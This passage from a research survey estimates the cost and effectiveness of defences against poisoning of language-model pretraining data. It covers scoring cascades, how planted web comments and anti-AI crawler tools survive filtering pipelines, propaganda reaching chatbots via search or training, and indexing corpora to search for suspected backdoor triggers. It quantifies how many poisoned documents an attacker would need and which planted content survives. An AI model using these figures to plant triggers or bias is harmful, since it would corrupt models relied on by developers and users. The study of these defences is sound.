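These shares are for one training run. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that the cost of annotating a corpus doesn't depend on the size of the model, and that developers can reuse the annotations for later models. They can reuse poison scores too, but have to score the corpus again when someone invents a better detector or learns of a new attack.

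### What real projects spent

Several teams have reported how long it took to score a corpus. The last column shows the time the formula predicts at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Project | Scorer | Tokens | Reported GPU-hours | Predicted GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier, about 110 million parameters | 15 trillion | 6,000 | 2,300 |
| Essential-Web | Language model, 500 million parameters | 24 trillion | 90,000 | 16,700 |
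| *Deep Ignorance* | Word list, then ModernBERT | 550 billion | 2,900 | 53 |

The FineWeb-Edu figure from Penedo and colleagues comes to about $18,000 at the current H100 price. That classifier accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) applied it to longer texts by scoring each chunk and averaging the results. A poison filter would have to keep the highest chunk score instead, which costs no more.

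*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes how the company Essential AI labelled all 23.6 billion web documents in its Essential-Web corpus by subject, page type and quality. The job took about a week on 512 AMD MI300X chips. That is far longer than the formula predicts, partly because the model wrote its labels out, and a language model generates text one token at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently.

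Essential AI measured this effect on its labelling task:

| Model | Instructions | Output | Documents per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | full | long | 1.4 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | full | long | 5.1 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | full | short | 50.9 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | none | short | 70.3 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | none | score only | 189.2 |

Making the model 64 times smaller made it only 3.6 times faster. Cutting its output from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster. Essential AI used the fourth version. A poison detector needs only a score, so it could probably use the last version, which would take about 35,000 GPU-hours to score the whole corpus.

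The gap between operation counts and GPU time is largest for *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues report that their biology filter used 0.83 percent as many operations as training. About two thirds of those operations went to producing labels and synthetic documents with Llama models, which is done once and need not grow with the corpus. The filtering itself should have taken about 53 GPU-hours, but the run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. The word list runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs may have been idle for much of that time. If training ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each GPU, it took about 22,000 GPU-hours, and the filtering run took about 13 percent as many. Operation counts can therefore greatly understate the GPU time a small filter takes, although better engineering could presumably close most of this gap.

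The cheapest filters, such as fastText, don't need GPUs. FastText is a classifier that represents a document by the average of numbers assigned to its words and short phrases. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs. If a CPU-hour costs 4 cents, the whole run costs $3,200.

### A frontier model as judge

At the other extreme, a developer could have one of the best available models read every document. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Reading 15 trillion tokens would cost $120 million, not counting the instructions given to the model or the verdicts it writes.

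The judge also needs its instructions with every document, and a corpus of this size has about 21 billion documents of 700 tokens each. Storing the instructions between requests greatly reduces the cost, because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for stored input. The two instruction lengths in the table come from *propella-1*, whose specially trained models needed about 800 tokens, while general-purpose models received about 14,000.

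| | 800 tokens of instructions | 14,000 tokens of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | $120 million | $120 million |
| Instructions, stored | $3.4 million | $60 million |
| Instructions, sent anew each time | $137 million | $2.4 billion |
| Verdicts of 5 tokens | $4.3 million | $4.3 million |

With short, stored instructions, the total is about $128 million. That is some 260 times the cost of the 8-billion-parameter scorer and well above the $74 million for training the 400-billion-parameter model. If the judge wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the output alone would cost about $430 million. An Anthropic rate card lists a 50% discount on batch work for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The same discount here would reduce the $128 million to $64 million. A company that runs its own frontier model would pay less than these list prices, but it would still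 need chips that it could otherwise use for training.

### A worked cascade

A screening cascade avoids most of this cost by sending the expensive model only what cheaper stages have flagged. For *N* documents, with costs per document of *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, the total is

*N*(*c*₁ + *s*₁*c*₂ + *s*₁*s*₂*c*₃),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of documents that the first two stages pass on. The table applies this to the 15-trillion-token corpus. The pass rates and recalls are invented, since nobody has measured them for poison at this scale.

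| Stage | Documents read | Share passed on | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText classifier | 21.4 billion | 10% | 70% | $3,200 |
| 8-billion-parameter scorer | 2.14 billion | 1% | 90% | $49,000 |
| Frontier judge | 21.4 million | final verdict | 95% | $128,000 |

The cascade costs about $180,000. The judge accounts for 71 percent of this, even though it reads only one document in a thousand. It remains the largest expense as long as the scorer passes it more than about one document in 260.

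Overall recall is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 60 percent. The classifier, which is the cheapest stage, limits it most, and a perfect judge would raise it only to 63 percent. To raise it further, the developer has to loosen or remove the classifier, which leaves more documents for the later stages to process. Suppose that the classifier's recall rises to 90 percent when it passes on 30 percent of documents, and that the scorer still passes on 1 percent of what it receives.

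| First stage | Total cost | Recall | Documents an attacker must plant for 250 to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on 10% | $180,000 | 60% | about 620 |
| Passes on 30% | $530,000 | 77% | about 1,080 |
| None | $1.8 million | 86% | about 1,720 |

Spending ten times as much therefore makes the attacker plant less than three times as many documents. Raising the scorer's recall from 90 to 99 percent would help more. The cascade without a first stage would then have a recall of 94 percent, and the attacker would need about 4,200 documents. The developer's cost would stay roughly the same.

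### Deleting one word at a time

Some methods have to process each document many times. ONION, a perplexity method, scores a text of *n* words once in full and once with each word deleted, or *n* + 1 times. A 700-token document has roughly 525 words, so scoring it takes about 526 times as much compute as a single pass. Scoring the 15-trillion-token corpus this way with an 8-billion-parameter scorer would take 88 million GPU-hours and cost about $260 million, three and a half times as much as training the 400-billion-parameter model.

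Even this is an underestimate, because a longer document has more words to delete and takes longer to score each time, so the compute required grows with the square of its length. Two documents of 50 and 1,000 words have an average length of 525, but testing every word deletion takes about 955 times as much compute as scoring both documents once.

A program can save about half the work by reusing the probabilities of the words before the deleted one, since the deletion doesn't change them. Scoring short windows separately saves more, because the program rescores only the window that contained the deleted word. With 50-token windows, the factor falls from over 500 to about 40. A developer could also run the method only on the 0.1 percent of documents that reach the last stage of the cascade, which would cost about $260,000 even without these savings.

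An ordinary windowed perplexity filter doesn't have this problem, because a single pass of the model gives the probability of every token, and averaging these over windows takes almost no extra computation.

### Is compute or accuracy the limit?

For a large laboratory, the limit on scoring every document is mostly the scorer's accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter scorer adds less than 1 percent to the compute of a large dense training run, and even a 70-billion-parameter scorer would add only about 6 percent. Laboratories that own their chips also pay less than the rental price. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) priced one job, extracting data from scientific papers, at $3,233 on the team's own GPUs and $12,448 on rented ones.

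More compute helps only if it improves the detector. The informed judge in the experiments by Draganov and colleagues had a recall of at most 5.8 percent. At that recall, an attacker would have to plant about 265 documents instead of 250, however much the developer had spent on scoring. Compute would limit a large laboratory only if the one detector that worked were a frontier model reading every page.

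An open project has a tighter budget. Scoring the Dolma 3 pool with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 103,000 GPU-hours and cost some $305,000. This is feasible, since Essential AI spent only slightly less GPU time on labels. But those labels help people build better training sets, whereas poison scores have no visible benefit unless there is an attack. The cost would be easier to justify if one project published its scores for everyone who uses the same corpus, though an attacker could study them too. The *propella-1* team has already released annotations for more than three billion documents.

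Academic groups don't have the compute to score a full web corpus with a large model. The largest training run in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took 3,905 H100 GPU-hours, about a fortieth of what it would take to score 15 trillion tokens with the 8-billion-parameter scorer. The main pretraining runs in *Search From the Start* (2026) took about 2,600 hours on newer chips. Scoring only the text that such a group trains on can still take more compute than the training. Scoring the 160 billion tokens used to train one 1.6-billion-parameter model in *Metadata Conditioning* would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 1,536 for training the model.

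These groups could still afford to test whether a detector's false positive rate is low enough. The test requires 120 million clean documents, and running an 8-billion-parameter model on them would take about 930 GPU-hours and cost less than $3,000.

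## Following planted text through crawling and filtering

A poison detector only has to catch what the rest of the pipeline lets through. Crawling, extraction and ordinary filtering discard most web pages, so much of what an attacker publishes may never reach a model. Two 2026 studies measured how much would get through. Graf and colleagues simulated comments planted on other people's websites, and Zhang and colleagues tracked the output of tools that some website owners already use against AI crawlers.

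### Planted comments

Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random web page ends with the comment in a corpus. They multiply three probabilities:

P(in corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. The extraction program used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9 percent of these planted comments.

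The pages then went through Dolma 3's filters. The rules about surface features passed 28.8 percent of pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what was left. Together that is 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5 percent. The chance of getting all the way into the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

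An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages. Nearly all of these attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, a number that spam software could easily handle.

The real number of attempts needed could be much higher. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23 percent let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03 percent and the number of attempts rises to roughly 820,000. Spam filters and human moderators would also stop some comments, but a simulation on saved pages can't measure how many.

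The target of 250 documents is also doubtful for comments. It comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues with documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the total length of the poison matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and therefore more than six million attempts.

The most important result for detection may be that the filters responded little to the planted text. Pages survived filtering 7.2 percent of the time with their original comments and 5.5 percent with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score each page as a whole and a comment is a small part of it, so whether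 a planted comment survives depends mostly on the rest of the page.

Adverts also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they did not work as a route into a corpus. Common Crawl saves a page's HTML without running its scripts, and most online adverts load only when a script runs. Of more than a million advert slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9 percent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots filled, but usually with a frame from another site, and the frame's contents are not part of the page's own text. About 5.6 percent of the adverts added text to the page, but none of that text came from an advertiser.

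### Rewriting as an accidental defence

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages that had already passed the filters, about 300 for each of four attacks.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
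| Harmful answer, for a jailbreak | 70.0% |
| Trigger attached to the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by repeated instructions | 1.0% |

Rewriting removes nearly all the gibberish. At a survival rate of 1.2 percent, an attacker would have to get about 21,000 gibberish documents through the earlier stages for 250 to remain. A detector would need almost 99 percent recall to do as well, and rewriting doesn't require the developer to find the gibberish or know the trigger. For the biased claims, the attacker would need only about 380 documents, because a good paraphrase preserves a text's claims.

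The jailbreak lost its trigger in most documents because the trigger was a meaningless string, which a model will drop when asked to rewrite text in good English. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive much more often. The team did not test a trigger like the file paths that Hu and colleagues used in their agent experiments. Rewriting a whole corpus also takes a lot of compute, since a language model has to generate about as much text as it reads.

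### Effects on small models

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments that survive can influence a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, to which they added questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the completion the attacker wanted than to the same completion with the company names swapped.

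Clean models chose the attacker's company 51 to 57 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
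| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the largest model was the most sensitive to small amounts of poison. Tuning then removed most of the effect. At the higher poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the added bias and the largest kept about 14 percent. These figures are for poison formatted as a chat transcript, which a simple filter could find. Poison without speaker labels was about as effective before tuning, but afterwards its effect in the largest model was −0.3 points, effectively zero.

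For the largest model, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, even the lowest rate of 0.001 percent amounts to 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. Planting that many would take nearly eight million attempts at the estimated chance of inclusion. The team also drew all the poison for each run from only 40 questions and answers, so each must have appeared hundreds of times. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 surviving comments would bias a model.

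### Defending against planted comments

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers extract comments separately from the main text of a page, then discard them or apply stricter filters to them. This would address the main weakness of the existing filters, because a comment's score would no longer depend on the quality of the article. Discarding all comments would be simplest, but some pages, such as forum threads, consist mostly of comments.

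Developers could also give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. If the two counts of comment pages are comparable, such pages make up about 0.8 percent of the crawl, so even checks that use a fair amount of compute per page would add little to the total. A third proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. The publishing system WordPress runs 85 percent of the pages with comments. Its default settings allowed anonymous comments in the team's tests on their own servers, so changing them could protect a large part of the web. But website owners have no particular reason to care about language models, and would presumably act mainly for the sake of their human readers.

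These measures matter most for languages with little web text, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of it.

### Tools deployed against AI crawlers

The comment study is a simulation, but people are already trying to spoil real training data. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Participating website owners forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, so the crawlers receive its output instead of the site's real pages. Futurism reported in January 2026, shortly after the launch, that a source had told The Register that the people behind the service work for major US AI companies.

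Zhang and colleagues studied Poison Fountain and two crawler traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine. A crawler trap generates endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time. The team ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and stopped it after 1,500 requests. It had found more than four new addresses for every page it fetched, and had over 5,000 left to visit. Nepenthes fills its pages with sentences from a simple statistical model of word order, so short phrases look normal but the full text makes no sense. Iocaine's pages contain little besides titles and links.

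In August 2026 the team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain. Three reviewers checked a sample of 322 for broken logic, false facts, calls to functions that don't exist and misuse of functions that do. They found at least one such defect in 66.5 percent of the code responses and 69.6 percent of the text responses. One sports report, for example, was fluent but named a baseball team that does not exist. Real code also has bugs, and the reviewers did not check ordinary code or web text in the same way, so it is unclear how much higher these rates are than normal.

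The team ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters for StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming. The filters passed 93.6 percent of it, compared with 95.0 percent of unfiltered code from GitHub. Filtering barely reduced the share of reviewed code that was defective, from 66.5 percent to 65.2 percent. One reason is that 99.7 percent of the code is syntactically valid, and it refers to missing software packages less often than the code in an established training set does.

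StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, but Poison Fountain serves code on web pages. These figures therefore show what would happen if someone uploaded that code to a site like GitHub.

### What happened to the text

For text, the share of documents that survived depended on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pipelines for FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, another open web corpus. The table shows the results for each.

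| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM-baseline's pipeline removed 99.9 percent of Poison Fountain's text, but it also removed 98.8 percent of the pages already in FineWeb. The first figure alone doesn't show that the pipeline is good at catching poison, because a low survival rate is evidence of detection only if clean text of the same kind survives much more often.

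Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, so real documentation is the best comparison. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3 percent of the real documentation, a smaller share than it kept of the poison. A single rule about the form of the words accounted for 97 percent of the poison that the pipelines removed, and the same rule removed the real documentation. Poison Fountain's text also seems to survive filtering more often than ordinary crawled pages, mostly because only 28 percent of those pages are in English. Among the English pages, 33 percent survived FineWeb's pipeline and 47 percent survived C4's.

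Whether planted text survived filtering depended on its formatting rather than its truth. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the team built its own trap pages and changed one layout feature at a time. Under FineWeb's pipeline, a single change lowered the survival rate from 91.9 to 16.4 percent, although the text was equally meaningless in both versions.

Quality classifiers did no better than fixed rules. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored text from Poison Fountain slightly higher on average than text from FineWeb (1.21 against 1.14). When the team ran DCLM-baseline's classifier without the earlier filters, it passed 42.6 percent of the poison, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages.

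Perplexity filtering failed on Poison Fountain, as it usually does on fluent poison. The Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. The filter worked very well on the traps, as long as the team removed the HTML first. HTML tags are so predictable that they lower a page's perplexity even when the text between them is nonsense. In one set of Nepenthes pages, 68.1 percent passed the filter with the tags left in, but only 1.2 percent passed with them removed.

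The team also tested poison from three published attacks, pairing each poisoned document with a clean version. The attacks target a movie review classifier, a programming assistant and a chatbot's safety training. In every comparison, the poisoned and clean versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other, and in several the poisoned version survived more often. The three web pipelines kept poisoned and clean movie reviews at the same rate, but a separate perplexity filter kept the poisoned reviews at a rate 3.4 points lower. All three attacks target later stages of training or other kinds of model, so these results are indirect evidence about pretraining poison. They suggest that the pipelines' failure is not limited to one tool.

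### Could a language model find the errors?

Zhang and colleagues also gave six language models the same instructions as the human reviewers and compared the verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The best judge, Kimi-K2, agreed with the reviewers on 80 percent of the documents. It called 59.6 percent of them defective and the reviewers called 68.0 percent defective, so chance alone would give agreement on

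0.596 × 0.680 + 0.404 × 0.320 = 0.535, or 53.5 percent.

Its kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = 0.57. The worst judge's kappa was 0.16. The human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people.

Three of the judges estimated the number of defective documents about right but were often wrong about which ones were defective. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, estimated a defect rate of 64.6 percent, close to the human figure, but its kappa was only 0.48. A developer who compared only the totals would have thought it was reliable. The judges were better at detecting invented functions and false facts, which they could recognise from a line or two, than broken logic, which usually requires following the whole document.

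These results probably understate what is now possible. All six models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, and they apparently had to judge code without running it. But even a perfect judge of correctness would also flag honest mistakes and miss poison that contains no errors.

### Tool output in real corpora

Zhang and colleagues also searched Common Crawl for the tools' output. They collected addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, narrowed them down to eight that were supposed to serve generated text, and downloaded every stored page from those eight. Three had tool output in the crawls from January to June 2026, with 564 distinct documents in total.

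| Source | Stored copies | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own crawler trap | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |

The total is incomplete. Iocaine's developer ran two sites that nobody had disclosed in the Reddit posts, and these accounted for another 4,353 documents. But Common Crawl had stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain, the one tool designed to teach models false things, and all 14 came from its developer's own server. The team checked one independent website that used Poison Fountain and found no record of it in Common Crawl.

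The team then searched FineWeb. Its latest crawl at the time was from June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they could look only for Nepenthes pages. They scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls and found one. Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls, and FineWeb's pipeline passes about 3 percent of such pages, so the expected number was 36 × 0.03 ≈ 1. This agreement suggests that the reproduced pipeline behaves like the real one.

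The team found that page because they knew its address. Searching for Poison Fountain's content would not have worked, because the service generates new text for every request. Each error that the reviewers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. The text that did recur, such as licence notices and real function names, also appears in ordinary documents. A program looking for invented names in code wrongly flagged 61.5 percent of genuine names.

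Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers follow public disclosures of these tools and use them to identify suspect sources. This takes little effort, and it may work for now because the movement is small. Only 4.6 percent of the anti-AI actions they found on Reddit involved data poisoning, and Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the forum devoted to it. But a site owner who sends crawlers to the service without disclosing it will not appear on any list, and the output will seem to come from an ordinary website.

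Constant variation probably also makes the poison less effective. In the experiments where 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, all of them trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors are all different, so training doesn't reinforce any one of them, and the backdoor result doesn't apply. A few thousand such documents would add slightly to the mistakes already on the web.

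Neither study shows harm to a deployed model. Graf and colleagues trained only small models and used far more poison than their estimates suggest an attacker could easily plant. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models.

### Propaganda and live search

Reports that planted text has influenced commercial chatbots mostly concern propaganda. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the monitoring organisation NewsGuard said in early 2025 that the network was filling the internet with Kremlin narratives so that language models would repeat them.

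A chatbot can repeat a planted claim because the claim was in its training data or because it found the claim by searching the web. In the second case, the corpus could be clean, and no filter applied before training would have helped.

Timing can sometimes rule out training as the reason a chatbot repeats planted text. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, training can't have caused this, because developers don't collect a corpus and train a new model in a day.

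Recent audits of Russian propaganda also seem to be mainly about search. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested topics with little mainstream coverage. The models repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 and 71 percent of their answers, with 128 answers per model. GDI explains that when no mainstream outlet has covered a subject, a search finds only the sites that have.

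InternetUA also describes a study by Demos, a British think tank, of 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31 percent used them without naming their source, and 52 percent rejected them. Demos calls one of the techniques "RAG poisoning" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), in which false material is placed on credible-looking sites so that chatbots find it when they search. An auditor could separate the effect of search results from that of training data by asking the same questions with search turned off.

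### State media in training data

The evidence of an effect through training is better for Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus that includes text from Common Crawl, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword.

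The contents of commercial corpora are secret, so the team tested whether commercial models had memorised the state-coordinated news. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that news and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, so the phrases were probably in their training data.

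The team also gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The scripted articles would probably have less influence in an ordinary corpus, because the model had seen little Chinese before and received them in one concentrated batch.

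Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their findings has other possible explanations, and they think any influence so far has been unintentional. The articles were written for human readers, so they are not poisoned documents by the definition used here. But the articles do show that a government can place text in training data on a large scale without breaking into anything, and anyone who wanted to do this deliberately could use the same route.

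State media make up a much larger share of the available text in some smaller languages than in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured their presence in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. State media, including independent public broadcasters, supplied 0.19 percent of English pages in the most recent crawl, but 7.8 percent of all pages in Belarusian and 17.8 percent in Uyghur. Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent increase happened because independent outlets began to block crawlers, so the mix of sources in a corpus can change substantially without anyone planting more text.

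At least one developer has tried to remove propaganda before pretraining. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They first used blocklists of websites linked to Russian propaganda, but still found a lot of it in the remaining text. The Chinese results suggest why blocklists are not enough. Only 12 percent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site, and a filter that looks only at addresses would miss the rest.

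Bergmanis and colleagues then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian text. The method doesn't depend on knowing who published a page, so it can also catch copies on unknown sites. But it must also have removed a good deal of honest Russian writing on the same subjects, including work by people who disagree with their government.

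## Searching a corpus for suspected triggers

Poisoned documents are much easier to find if the developer has a string to look for. A phrase shared by 250 documents is easy to miss when a detector scores documents one at a time, but a developer who suspects that phrase can list every document that contains it. Reading trillions of tokens for each query would take too long, so search tools index the corpus once and then read only a tiny part of the data for each query.

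### How a suffix array works

The fastest of these tools use a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end, so a text of ten letters has ten suffixes. The suffix array lists their starting positions in alphabetical order of the suffixes. For the text "bananaband", the suffix array is the second column of this table.

| Row | Starting position | Suffix | Letter before it |
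|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | aband | n |
| 2 | 4 | anaband | n |
| 3 | 2 | ananaband | b |
| 4 | 8 | and | b |
| 5 | 1 | bananaband | none |
| 6 | 7 | band | a |
| 7 | 10 | d | n |
| 8 | 5 | naband | a |
| 9 | 3 | nanaband | a |
| 10 | 9 | nd | a |

Each occurrence of a pattern is the start of a suffix, and alphabetical order puts all those suffixes next to each other. To find "ban", a program starts near the middle, at row 5. That suffix begins with "ban", so the first match is in row 5 or higher up. The program then checks rows 2, 3 and 4, which all come before "ban" in the alphabet, so row 5 is the first match. It searches downwards in the same way. Row 8 comes too late, row 6 matches and row 7 does not. The matches are rows 5 and 6, so "ban" occurs twice, at positions 1 and 7.

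This is called binary search. Each step halves the number of rows left to check, so 5 trillion rows take about 42 steps.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses suffix arrays of tokens, rather than letters, to index four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) with 5 trillion tokens in total. Each token takes 2 bytes for the text and 5 for its suffix array entry, or 35 terabytes for all four corpora. The index stays on disk and needs no GPU. Indexing the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a string in RedPajama took less than 20 milliseconds on average, even for strings of 1,000 tokens. The same lookup gives the position of every match, so the tool can also retrieve the documents. Queries can combine strings with AND and OR.

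### A smaller index

A suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44 percent of the size of the text with an FM-index, a structure common in bioinformatics. The index stores the last column of the table, with shorter codes for more common letters, and only every 32nd starting position. A program can rebuild the text from that column, so the index doesn't need a separate copy.

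The program searches for a pattern from its last letter to its first. For "ban", it begins with rows 8 to 10, which start with "n". All three have an "a" before them, so "an" occurs three times. The "a"s appear in the same order in the last column as at the start of the suffixes, so the "a" in row 6 corresponds to row 1, and those in rows 8 to 10 correspond to rows 2 to 4. Two of those last three rows have a "b" before them, so "ban" occurs twice.

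Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text from the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. The index takes up 20 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors could build it in 50 days. At 4 cents per processor-hour, that costs about $6,100, far less than scoring a similar amount of text with a large language model. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. At the same compression, the index would take up about 440 terabytes.

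The smaller index is slower to search. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, and counting one of 1,000 characters takes 8 seconds in one of the crawls and 25 in DCLM-baseline. However, the index works on raw bytes instead of tokens, so a query can start or end in the middle of a word.

### Counting and tracing

A search result is easier to interpret if the developer knows what else is in the corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents WIMBD, a toolkit they applied to ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes. It combines a conventional search engine, whose index is about twice the size of the text, with programs that count duplicates, common phrases and documents per website. About half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, so 250 matches there might come from far fewer distinct pages.

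*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from a model's output to its training data. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It covers all the training data of three of Ai2's OLMo models, which for the largest is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

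A developer could use OLMoTrace to look for the source of a strange answer without knowing the trigger. It would not help if the answer were random gibberish, which probably matches nothing in the corpus. The OLMoTrace team warns that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

### Where a suspicion can come from

An incident can lead a developer to suspect a trigger. For example, if an agent runs a command that nobody asked for, the developer can search the corpus for that command and for any unusual strings in the prompt.

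Another source of search terms is public disclosure by the people who plant the poison, such as the Reddit posts that name websites using anti-AI tools. Infini-gram mini also indexes metadata, so if a corpus records where each document came from, a developer can search for the disclosed address even if the planted text has no fixed phrase.

A developer can also search for strings that an attacker would value, such as commands that download and run programs, or the names of the developer's own products and tools. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) shows that searching for a long list of known patterns is feasible. It reports that Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files, for leaked passwords and access keys. The scan found 221,303 distinct credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Somebody had pasted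 one of the keys into a chatbot, and it ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 18 copies then appeared in other datasets, so deleting a harmful document from one dataset may leave many copies elsewhere.

The scan is good evidence about scale but little evidence of how accurately a search would detect poison. Many credentials have a recognisable format, and a scanner can test whether one works by trying to log in with it. A trigger can be any string, and no equivalent test can confirm that a match is poison.

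### Reconstructing a trigger from a trained model

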